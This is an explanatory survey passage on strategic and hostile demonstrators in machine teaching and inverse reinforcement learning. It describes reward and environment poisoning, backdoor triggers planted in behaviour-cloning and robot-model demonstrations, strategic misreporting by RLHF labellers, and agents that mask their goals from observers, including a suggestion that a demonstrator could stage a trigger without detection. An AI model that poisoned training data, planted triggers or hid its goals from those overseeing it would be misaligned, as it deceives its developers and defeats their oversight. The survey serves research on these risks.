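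If the person makes two paperclips, they are worth 2v, and the robot's 90 paperclips add 90v, for a total of 92v. If the person makes one of each, the pair is worth 1, and the robot's 50 of each add 50, for a total of 51. Two paperclips are therefore better only if v is above 51/92, or about 0.55. By the same reasoning, two staples are better only if v is below 41/92, or about 0.45. Between those values, the person should make one of each, although someone acting alone would do so only if v were exactly 0.5.

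Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 reward functions. A simulated person moved a robot around a grid for the first half of each episode, and the robot acted alone for the second half. In one illustrated example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. A second demonstrator balanced its own reward against what the robot would infer, and it visited both good areas. Across the simulation, robots taught by the second kind of demonstrator inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward.

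How much the robot could learn also depended on how competent it expected the person to be. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour. When it expected near-perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same trajectory, so the person could not show which was right. The robot did best when it expected a moderate number of mistakes.

### What the teacher has to know

These teachers all know how the learner turns demonstrations into a policy. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) shows that a teacher can teach without knowing the learner's update rule if it can see the learner's current policy. At each step, the teacher picks the trajectory with the highest ratio of its probability under the teacher's policy to its probability under the learner's. If the teacher would follow a trajectory with probability 0.5 and the learner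 with probability 0.01, the ratio is 50. If the learner would follow it with probability 0.4, the ratio is only 1.25, and demonstrating it would teach the learner little.

The method works for both IRL and behaviour-cloning learners. In a driving simulation with eight kinds of road, it taught IRL learners faster than showing demonstrations in random order, and faster than Brown and Niekum's method, which chooses its demonstrations in advance. It worked about as well when the teacher could check the learner's policy only once every 40 steps. But a demonstrator whose recordings go into someone else's training set may never observe the learner.

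Even a teacher that can watch the learner may not know which features the learner perceives. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row that have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent must move left or right at every step, so it does best by going to the right-hand end and alternating between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 a step. If the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell, and tries to match how often the demonstrator is there, it may instead go to the left-hand end and alternate between the first two cells. This matches the demonstration equally well, but the average reward is −0.75 a step.

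A teacher that knows about this blind spot can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle cell and alternates between it and the cell to its right. This policy yields a reward of 0.25 per step. The learner may still choose the mirror image, but that yields −0.25 instead of −0.75. Demonstrating the best policy therefore doesn't give the best worst-case result. Blind spots are also a problem for a manipulator, because it can't control which of the matching policies the learner adopts.

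To measure the problem, Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here w* is the vector of true reward weights, scaled to length one, and the matrix A converts the true features into those the learner perceives. Any v with Av = 0 is a change that the learner can't detect, so ρ measures how much reward can depend on such changes. If the learner exactly matches the demonstration in the features it perceives, the difference in reward between teacher and learner is at most ρ times the distance between their true feature totals. In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, its maximum, because the only cell the learner can detect has no effect on the reward. ρ would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also detect the right-hand end, and to 0.45 if it could also detect both ends.

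Demonstrations alone can't reduce this risk. Haug and colleagues instead let the teacher add features, for instance by fitting a sensor to a robot, each time choosing the one that lowers ρ the most. In their simulations, learners often did well even when ρ was fairly high, so the bound is a pessimistic forecast of how well a learner will usually do.

A learner may also understand a demonstration but be unwilling or unable to copy it. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) simulated learners that collect objects on a grid but prefer to avoid certain cells. The most valuable objects, worth 1.0 each, were near cells that many learners avoided, and other objects were worth 0.9 or 0.2. A teacher that ignored the learners' preferences demonstrated the best policy, which was to go to one of the most valuable objects and stay there. Learners with no preferences earned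 7.99 on average from this teacher. Those that avoided some cells earned 0.01 or less, because they wouldn't go where the teacher went and had learned nothing about the other objects.

A teacher that took the learners' preferences into account demonstrated objects they were willing to collect. With this teacher, the learners with the fewest cells to avoid earned 7.20, and those with the most earned 1.30. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that a teacher that doesn't know the learner's constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than one that ignores them. With feedback after each round, their adaptive teachers soon did nearly as well as a fully informed one. Firm constraints also limit a manipulator, since no demonstration will make the learner break them.

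A single set of demonstrations may have to teach several different learners. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) describes two learners choosing between an easy action, which leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and a more ambitious one, which leads to a reward of 2 at every step after a short delay. The ambitious action always works for the first learner but often fails for the second, which then has to try again. With a discount of 0.9, the easy action is worth 9 to either learner. The ambitious action is worth 16.2 to the first learner, but only about 5.6 to the second if it works one time in twenty. Demonstrating either action therefore teaches one learner the wrong lesson, and both have to guess if the teacher demonstrates neither. Lopes and Melo prove that one set of demonstrations can teach a target reward to two inverse reinforcement learners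 only if the same policy is optimal for both under that reward. In some other kinds of machine learning, a teacher can always overcome differences between learners by adding more examples.

One proposal is to teach learners together whatever they have in common and teach the rest separately. In a simulation of learning to brush one's teeth, one of two learners couldn't hold two objects at once. The pair lost an average of 4 per cent of the attainable value when a joint lesson was designed for one of them, and 50 per cent when it was designed for the other. Separate lessons and the combined approach both avoided any loss, but separate lessons required demonstrations equal to 90 per cent of the number of states, while the combined approach needed 80 per cent. In randomly generated problems, the combined approach reduced the number of demonstrations by about 30 per cent.

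The impossibility result applies to a teacher that wants each learner to do what is best given its own abilities. A manipulator may only want them all to do the same thing, such as take the long route and leave the short one clear. Lopes and Melo also show that learners with different abilities will learn the same policy if they all see the same action demonstrated in each state. If the demonstrations leave out some states, the learners may infer different actions for them. A manipulator that wants uniform behaviour from a mixed group therefore has to demonstrate its preferred action in many more states than it would for a single learner it knew well.

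## What can a hostile demonstrator do with a share of the training data?

In machine teaching, the teacher usually supplies all of the learner's data. But many learners train on data pooled from several sources, and a hostile demonstrator controls only some of it. Security researchers study this problem as data poisoning, in which an attacker changes part of the training data so that the learner learns a model that suits the attacker.

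### Poisoning as hostile teaching

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that poisoning is machine teaching with an unwelcome target. The attacker starts from an existing dataset D₀, changes it to D, and solves

minimise risk(θ̂) + effort(D, D₀), where θ̂ = Learn(D)

The risk measures how far the learned model θ̂ is from what the attacker wants, and the effort measures how much the attacker changed the data.

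One of their examples uses records of how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the line flat. If effort is measured as the sum of the squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort adjusts almost every year, by at most about 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, it alters only the last year, by about 170 days. An analyst would notice the 170-day change at once but could easily miss the smaller ones.

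Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows exactly how the learner works, which they call a strong assumption.

### Rewriting recorded rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, applied this approach to agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner averages the rewards for each action in each state, estimates where each action leads, and computes the best policy for the world it has estimated. The attacker may change only the rewards, from r⁰ to r. It picks a target policy π† and solves

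minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ so that Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner expects from taking action a in state s and following π† afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The margin ε makes the target policy clearly the best.

One of Ma and colleagues' examples is small enough to solve by hand. An agent is in one of two places, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The dataset has one record of each action in each place. The best policy is to stay, but the attacker wants the learner to move at every step, with a margin of 1.

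Let x be the poisoned reward for staying and y the poisoned reward for moving. Moving forever is worth y / (1 − 0.9), or 10y. Staying once and then moving forever is worth x + 0.9 × 10y, or x + 9y. Moving is therefore better by the required margin of 1 if 10y ≥ x + 9y + 1, or y ≥ x + 1. With the true rewards, y is 1 less than x, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 2 in each place. If the penalty for a change grows faster than its size, the attacker minimizes the total penalty by subtracting 1 from the reward for staying and adding 1 to the reward for moving.

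| Action | True reward | Long-run value | Poisoned reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A learner trained on the poisoned records moves at every step. It expects a total reward of 10 and earns nothing.

Ma and colleagues prove that such an attack exists for any target policy, as long as the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair and the data cover every pair. The attacker can record a reward of (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for every other action, where γ is the discount factor. The target action then has a long-run value of ε, and every other action has a long-run value of 0.

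The proof doesn't limit the size of the rewards or the number of records the attacker may change. Suppose the dataset had 100 records of each action in each place. The attacker could shift an average by 1 by changing the reward in a single record by 100, although an estimator designed to tolerate bad records would probably ignore that record. If the attacker had to keep every reward between 0 and 1 to avoid suspicion, it would need to falsify more than half of the records. The share is this large because the honest averages for the two actions differ by the whole permitted range. When they are close, a much smaller share is enough.

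Some targets can also be impossible to achieve when the learner generalises across states. Ma and colleagues attacked a controller that models the world as linear and its losses as quadratic. It can learn only policies that would be optimal for some quadratic loss, so the attacker must choose a target from among those. In a simulation with 400 records, the attack redirected a vehicle to a different destination with changes that amounted to only about 0.6 per cent of the size of the original rewards.

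### Changing the environment itself

An attacker may be able to alter the learner's surroundings rather than its records. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) consider attackers that change either an agent's rewards or its transitions, meaning where each action leads, in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They prove that a reward attack is also always feasible in their setting, where the agent maximises its average reward per step.

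Transition attacks are not always feasible. In the example with two places, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0 wherever the agent is. An agent that always moves earns 0 however the attacker changes the transitions, so no transition attack can make moving the better policy. If the reward instead depended on the place, with 1 for each step in the first and 0 for each step in the second, the attacker could make moving the better policy by having it lead to the first place and having staying lead to the second.

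Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on this idea. The attacker leaves the target actions alone and makes the others lead more often to the worst state. This works if the target policy's immediate and future rewards are far enough above what that state offers. It can't work if all rewards are nearly equal, because then no state is bad enough to serve as a punishment. In a simulation with four states, attacks on rewards always succeeded, but attacks on transitions became impossible once the target policy had to outperform the alternatives by more than 0.85. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), let the attacker change rewards and transitions together, which reduced the size of the changes needed.

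They also studied an attacker that interferes while the agent is still learning. This attacker has to know the environment but not the agent's algorithm, as long as the agent is a no-regret learner, one whose average reward approaches that of the best policy available. The attacker leaves the target actions untouched and makes the alternatives worse. In the example with two places, it could leave the reward for moving at 0 and replace the reward for staying with −1. As the agent chooses to stay less often, the attacker has less to change, so the average amount it changes per step approaches zero. A peer could sometimes have a similar effect through its own actions alone, since they are part of the other agent's environment.

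Reward attacks of this kind that need little total change to the rewards aren't always possible either. *When Can You Poison Rewards* (2026) gives the exact condition that separates vulnerable environments from robust ones in linear environments, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of features that different actions share. Suppose a learner assumes that reward is a straight-line function of speed. No set of recorded rewards can make it rate the middle of three speeds above both of the others, because one end of a straight line is always at least as high as the middle. In a robust environment, the attacker can make a standard no-regret learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode only by continuing to change the rewards by about as much per episode as it did at the start.

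### Hidden rules in demonstrations

A behaviour clone ignores rewards, so an attacker has to change the states or actions it learns from. A small share of the data may be enough if the hostile demonstrations have a feature that the honest ones lack. Suppose 97 honest trips turn left at a fork and 3 hostile ones turn right. If nothing else distinguishes them, the clone will turn right only 3 per cent of the time. But if a red sign is visible on the hostile trips and on none of the others, the clone may learn to turn right whenever it sees one, because those 3 trips are its only evidence about what to do when the sign is there.

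A hidden rule of this kind is called a backdoor, and the cue that activates it is called the trigger. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested backdoors in Car Racing, a simulated driving game with five actions. They trained an expert driver by reinforcement learning and recorded its driving as demonstrations. They then added a red patch, three pixels by three, to the corner of some of the images in which the expert was accelerating. They didn't change the expert's actions, so each poisoned record still showed sensible driving.

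Adding the patch to 5 per cent of the acceleration images, or 2.31 per cent of the whole dataset, was enough to make the resulting policies accelerate in 96 per cent of images with the patch, compared with 31 per cent for policies trained on clean data. Without the patch, they drove almost as well as the clean policies, with an average score of 839 against 841, so a developer who tested only ordinary driving would have had no reason to suspect anything. Scores on ordinary driving collapsed only when more than about 70 to 80 per cent of the acceleration images had the patch.

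The damage depended heavily on when the trigger appeared. Accelerating on a straight road does little harm, but accelerating in a sharp bend can take the car into situations that no demonstration covered, where a clone's mistakes tend to multiply. Kalra and colleagues let an attacker show the trigger up to 100 times, either at random or only when the policy assigned almost all probability to actions other than accelerating. They also tried a patch of random noise, which is harder to notice.

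| Trigger | Score without it | Shown at random moments | Shown at chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise patch | 858 | 842 | 577 |

The score of −4,732 averages very uneven results, with a standard error of about 1,180, but the difference from random timing is still clear. The noise patch did much less damage, probably because the policies had learned a less reliable association between it and accelerating. These results come from one game and one type of neural network, and the attacker always wanted the same action.

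Poisoning corrupts the data a policy learns from, whereas attacks such as those in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) distort a trained policy's inputs during use.

### Robots that learn from shared recordings

Three studies from 2026 tested backdoors in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers often train a pretrained model further on demonstrations of their own task, sometimes including recordings other people shared online.

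Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a small open model to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They used 320 clean demonstrations and added zero, one or three poisoned ones, which paired an instruction containing a made-up trigger word with the action of holding a fixed pose. All three versions of the model succeeded about half the time on normal instructions. When the instruction contained the trigger word, the version with one poisoned demonstration still moved the arm roughly as it should, but its success rate fell to 6.7 per cent. With three, the arm went to the fixed pose and stayed there, so the success rate was zero.

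The trigger word caused some of this drop, since the model trained without poisoned demonstrations succeeded only 27.8 per cent of the time when the word was present. But poisoning clearly caused the arm to lock in place, and the normal success rate did not reflect this.

In this experiment, the attacker only wanted the robot to fail. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that making it do something specific is much harder. In that paper, the attacker wants the robot to ignore its instructions whenever a certain object is present, and to pick up that object and place it on a plate. With 1 per cent of the demonstrations poisoned, two earlier attacks adapted to this goal disrupted the original task in 70 to 94 per cent of simulated trials, depending on the model, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 8 to 18 per cent. It nearly always reached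 for the right object but often failed to put it down properly. A few poisoned demonstrations may therefore be enough to make a robot start a new task, but too few to make it finish reliably.

Huang and colleagues' own method completed the attacker's task in 78 per cent of trials and lowered normal performance by about 4 percentage points. But it requires far more power than a demonstrator would usually have. The attacker uses the model's internals to design the trigger object and controls training so that clean and poisoned demonstrations update separate parts of the model.

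In tests on one model, the design of the object mattered most. The full training method succeeded only 20 per cent of the time with an ordinary object, while a simpler method that mixed the two kinds of demonstration succeeded 69 per cent of the time with the specially designed object. Further training on clean demonstrations only lowered the full method's success rate on that model from 86 to 73 per cent.

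On a real robot arm, with 2 poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks, the method completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and disrupted the original task in 72.

### How much the attacker needs

In the early theory, the attacker can rewrite any record in the dataset, whereas a demonstrator normally controls only what it contributes. This restriction may do little to protect robots. Bühler and Schutera report that one open collection already held 481 community datasets with about 22,900 demonstrations. If an attacker had to poison 1 per cent of a collection that size, it would need to contribute about 230 demonstrations. It might need far fewer if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Bühler and Schutera cite Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned samples were enough for language models of very different sizes, but nobody has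 shown that this holds for robots.

An attacker seems to need less knowledge of a learner to sabotage it than to control it. Kalra and colleagues caused failures without tailoring the poisoned data to a model's internals, as did Bühler and Schutera. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model and can only train a rough substitute. They used the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger and made the robot fail in more than 90 per cent of triggered trials, across five models and five real tasks. By contrast, the one method that reliably produced a complete behaviour of the attacker's choice relied on detailed access to the model.

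The attacker must also make the trigger appear once the robot is in use. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this, because resetting the arm's joints is part of the job. The technician would also need access to the training data, so the scenario is possible but rather narrow. If the trigger is a word, the attacker has to get it into the robot's instructions. A demonstrator that will later be near the learner has an easier task, because it can bring the trigger with it. Backdoors also have a legitimate use, since a dataset's owner could include a harmless one and later use it to check whether someone had trained a model on the data without permission.

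Finally, a demonstrator that the learner watches directly has to perform the behaviour it wants others to copy. It can't show a move it is unable to make or an outcome that the environment would not produce. It also has to accept any loss of reward, like the traveller who gave up 4 points in every round spent on the long route. An attacker that edits files can avoid performing the behaviour. Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned demonstrations from existing recordings, and Ma and colleagues' attacker only changes numbers.

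The attack on Car Racing suggests a way round this, because it used only good driving. A demonstrator might create the same false association by keeping a particular object in view whenever it accelerated. It would lose almost no reward, and anyone who checked the recordings would see only genuine, sensible actions. Kalra and colleagues edited images instead of staging scenes, so it isn't clear how well this would work. The demonstrator would need to keep the object out of view the rest of the time, and other people's recordings could weaken the association if they included similar objects.

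## Does it pay to misstate or hide one's goals when being watched?

Demonstrators can have a reason to mislead even when they aren't hostile. When several people teach the same robot and want different things from it, each may gain by showing whatever moves its behaviour closer to what they want. An agent with rivals may want to hide its goals from them. Misleading usually means giving up something the demonstrator would rather have done, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the demonstrator loses and how much the learner's later behaviour matters.

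### Several teachers, one robot

In cooperative IRL, a person and a robot share one reward, so the person never gains by misleading the robot. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that serves several people with different rewards. It watches each of them act, infers what they want, and then maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person's utility is

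U = α · V(demonstration) + (1 − α) · V(robot)

V(demonstration) is the reward the person earns while demonstrating, and V(robot) is the reward the person gets from the robot's later behaviour. The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with how long the robot will act. With three rounds of demonstration and ten of copying, as in the two-route example, α would be 3/13, or about 0.23.

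When α is close to zero, the demonstration hardly matters in itself, so people choose it almost entirely for its effect on the robot, as they would a vote. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that a deterministic voting rule gives every voter a best vote that doesn't depend on how the others vote only if a single voter decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. Any other rule sometimes rewards tactical voting, as when supporters of a hopeless third candidate do better by voting for their second choice. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same holds for robots that learn from demonstrations when α is small enough. Adding randomness doesn't help much, since the only random rules that avoid the problem are lotteries over rules in which one person picks from a menu or only two outcomes are possible.

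The theorem implies that some combination of preferences will give someone a reason to mislead, but not that most will. Fickinger and colleagues illustrate this in a five-by-six grid, where the reward depends on three features and each trajectory lasts 40 steps. The robot pools one trajectory from each of two people. It then uses maximum-entropy IRL to look for a reward function that reproduces the average features of the demonstrations, while assuming as little else as possible about behaviour.

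The second person's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second person, a solver found a misleading trajectory that served the second person better than an honest one.

The solver's demonstrations overcorrect for the first person's. Suppose the second person wants the robot to spend 30 of its 40 steps on green cells, and the first person's trajectory spends 20 there. An honest demonstration of 30 would bring the average to only 25, so the second person spends all 40 steps on green cells, which brings it to 30. The solver finds only approximate best responses, and the experiment covers one small grid, so the result shows that an incentive to misstate one's goals exists but not how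 common it is.

If conflict creates the incentive to manipulate, agents that expect people to want similar things might have less of it. The forum post *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes a hypothetical case in which two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines to suit its user. One assistant can stop the other user from giving feedback, and so influence what the other assistant makes. But if it assumes the two users have similar preferences, the other user's feedback is also evidence about what its own user wants, so it has a reason not to interfere. A commenter objected that this reason disappears once the assistant has learned enough about its own user.

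### Making a lie expensive

Fickinger and colleagues also look for rules under which people would choose to be honest. In their main example, people take turns operating the robot. On each turn a person picks one of several options and receives its reward, which the robot can't see. After everyone has had T turns, the robot counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and carries out the winning option once.

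Every time a person picks something other than their favourite, they lose at least Δ, the gap between their best and second-best options. To change their vote, they have to do this on at least half of their turns, for a total loss of at least TΔ/2. The most they could gain from the robot's final action is R*, the value of their favourite. Misleading the robot therefore can't pay if

T > 2R*/Δ

This means more than six turns for someone who values their favourite at 0.6 and their next choice at 0.4. It means more than 51 turns if those values are 0.51 and 0.49, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses very little by lying.

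The guarantee depends heavily on the robot acting only once. If the robot repeated the winning option 1,000 times, the possible gain would be 1,000 times as large. The first person would then need more than 6,000 turns of demonstrating before honesty was sure to be best, which is longer than the robot would spend working.

Even a single demonstration can remove some of the temptation to mislead if people earn less by demonstrating an option they like less. Suppose three people vote among three options, the most popular wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options respectively. If people only announce their votes, the first person gets 0.33 on average by voting honestly, which creates a three-way tie, and 0.4 by switching to the second option. If people have to demonstrate their votes,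 the first person earns 0.5 during an honest demonstration and 0.33 on average afterwards, a total of 0.83. Switching would earn them 0.4 both times, a total of 0.8, so they do better by being honest. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in votes of this size, requiring demonstrations removes some opportunities to gain by misleading and never adds new ones.

A robot that knows everyone's favourite option may still choose badly. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 0.51, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.49. The compromise is worth 0.98 to them together and either favourite only 0.51, but honest people will never demonstrate the compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not picked it before. People who have already shown their favourite then do best by showing their second choice,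 then their third, and so on.

The robot uses these rankings, with some random choices mixed in, to pick options for the group. In the worst case, the best achievable total is the robot's total multiplied by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is the number of options. For ten options, this expression is about 4.8, but the bound also includes an unspecified constant multiplier. Even honest rankings can leave the group well short of the best outcome, because they don't show how strongly people feel.

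### When a lie is free

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is often used to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Labellers face no natural penalty for marking the worse output as better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who do this to influence the final policy. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences.

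Existing methods for combining different people's preferences fail this test. In one example, two labellers influence a choice between A and B, and the method picks the option with the higher total value.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to first labeller | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to second labeller | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first labeller reports when lying | 0 | 0.75 |
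| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeller lies by pretending to dislike the feature that the second labeller values. This raises the first labeller's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all of the group's value by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody really cares about, but that is plentiful in the option the labeller slightly prefers.

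A method that always made honesty the best strategy could also choose a poor policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same line of voting theory to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can do k times worse than the best policy. Suppose ten labellers face one option worth 1 to the first labeller and nothing to the rest, and another worth 0.99 to the first and 1 to everyone else. A method that always picks the first labeller's preferred option is strategyproof, but here it yields a total of 1 instead of 9.99. A method limited to two fixed outcomes can do just as badly if neither outcome is good.

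They avoid this result by adding assumptions. Their method assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner estimates each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case value.

Labellers gain nothing by exaggerating when the method uses the median of their weights. If three labellers give a feature weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2, and it stays there if the third labeller claims a weight of 50. The argument also requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, because otherwise a labeller might lie about one feature to influence another. With perfect estimates, honesty is always best. With n comparisons per labeller and d features, the possible gain from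 lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons have to cover every policy that a lie might bring about, whereas methods that assume labellers are honest need good data only about the best policy.

The price in accuracy appears in the bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and the quality of the data, it is

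√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term arises because the method uses a median, but the group's total welfare depends on the average. The second comes from errors in the estimated weights. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

Lopsided preferences cause a further problem. Suppose a third of labellers give a feature a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it −0.1. The average is about 0.23, so the group as a whole would benefit from more of the feature, but the median is −0.1, so the method would minimise it. The bound relies on the median approaching the average as more labellers join, which would not happen in a population like this one.

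### Behaviour that barely fits the truth

Some demonstrators only want to hide their goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes how a radar could do this. The radar adapts its signals to its target, and an adversary that worked out what the radar was trying to maximise could predict its behaviour and jam it.

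The adversary in this case uses a test that economists developed for shoppers. It observes the prices p and purchases β on several days and asks whether any utility function could explain them. According to Afriat's theorem, one can if there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of days k and s,

φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k p_k · (β_s − β_k)

φ is how much the shopper values a day's purchases, and λ is the value of having a little more to spend. The inequality means that if another day's purchases would have been better, they must have cost enough more at today's prices to explain why the shopper didn't buy them. The same calculation gives the adversary a set of utility functions that fit the data. Krishnamurthy's method, inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, alters the radar's responses so that its true utility satisfies these inequalities by only a small margin.

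For example, a hypothetical shopper has 12 to spend each day on apples and pears, and her utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. On the first day an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and on the second day the prices are reversed. The baskets she buys on the two days give her equal utility, so the inequality requires only that the other day's basket would have cost at least as much as the one she bought. The margin depends on how much the other basket's cost exceeds her budget.

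| Apples and pears, first day | Apples and pears, second day | Excess cost of the other basket | Utility each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 3 and 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 5 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 16 |

She loses less than 3 per cent of her utility if she halves the excess and 11 per cent if she removes it. In the last row she buys equal amounts of apples and pears at any price, so an observer might well conclude that she uses them only in pairs. The first steps away from her best choice lose her little utility because utility is nearly flat around its peak, while the evidence changes steadily.

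In Krishnamurthy's method, the radar sets a masking coefficient η between 0 and 1, then searches for the responses that lose the least utility while reducing the margin to at most 1 − η times its original size. The search may miss the best responses because the problem can have many local solutions. In simulations that Krishnamurthy cites, the radar masked its utility substantially with only a small loss in performance.

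Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to an adversary that knows what the radar is maximising and wants to discover the radar's resource limit. The radar hides the limit by departing from it slightly. In a simulation of 100 rounds, stronger masking required larger departures. The simulation varied η, the radar's own setting for the margin, from 0.05 to 0.95, so it doesn't show how far wrong the adversary's estimate would be.

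Even with a low margin, the true utility is still in the set of utilities that fit the data. It lies close to the edge of that set, so an adversary that knew about the masking could look there first. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of an informed adversary to future work.

### Routes that suit several goals

An observer often has a short list of possible goals and sees only one journey. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a road that makes some progress towards all of them.

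They test two ways of planning such journeys. An ambiguous agent tracks how far its actions have fallen short of the best actions for each possible goal. It assumes that the observer finds a goal less likely the larger this shortfall is, with probabilities proportional to e raised to minus the shortfall. If the agent has wasted no steps on the way to X and one on the way to Y, the observer's probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. A move that wastes one step for X alone makes them equal again. The agent picks the action that leaves the probabilities most even while still making progress towards its real goal, and it drops false goals that are no longer plausible. An irrational agent instead gives extra weight to actions that make poor progress towards every goal.

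Liu and colleagues tested these agents on maps and in a version of the game Pacman, against an algorithm that assumed honest behaviour. At each point, they subtracted the probability the algorithm assigned to the true goal from the probability it assigned to the most likely false goal. The average difference was −0.24 for honest agents, −0.16 for ambiguous ones, and −0.13 and −0.009 for two versions of the irrational agent. The last figure means that the algorithm rated the true goal about as likely as the most likely false one. That version of the irrational agent sometimes travelled more than four times as far as an honest agent. The ambiguous agent took shorter routes than either irrational agent.

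In a second experiment, 69 people guessed the destination from partial routes after being warned that the agent might be hiding it. The deceptive agents generally misled them too, especially when there were five possible destinations instead of three. But the warning seems to have made honest agents' destinations harder to guess. After seeing a quarter of the route, people did little better than chance with any agent, and on average they thought a false destination more likely than the true one even when the agent was honest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants were expecting a trick.

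All the agents' goals became easier to infer as their journeys went on, because the agents eventually had to reach them. This kind of deceptive planning delays an observer's inference, which may be enough if the observer must act before the journey ends. It offers less protection against a learner that collects many complete journeys and applies IRL afterwards, a case Liu and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

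### When the observer expects a bluff

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models an observer that knows it may be deceived. The observer is a defender whose interests are exactly opposed to an attacker's, but only the attacker knows its own goal. The defender has to infer that goal from the attacker's actions while trying to stop the attacker.

In their example, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery in each of two rounds. The thief values the museum's contents at 2/3 and the gallery's at 1/3, and gets half that value on average if the guard is there too. A guard trained on old records, from a time when the thief preferred the gallery, guards the gallery twice, so the thief goes to the museum twice and earns 4/3. A guard with no such records tosses a coin in the first round, sees the thief at the museum, and goes there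 in the second. Against this guard, the thief earns an average of 1/2 in the first round and 1/3 in the second, for a total of 5/6.

However, the thief could do better against this second guard by bluffing. If the thief starts at the gallery, the first round is worth only 1/4, but the guard then goes to the gallery and leaves the museum open, which is worth 2/3. The total is 11/12. A guard who understands this should sometimes ignore what it saw. Suppose the guard knows that one building is worth twice as much to the thief as the other, but has no idea which. The thief's totals are then as follows:

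| Thief's first visit | Guard always follows | Guard follows 7 times in 8 | Guard tosses a coin again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum (honest) | 0.833 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Gallery (bluff) | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

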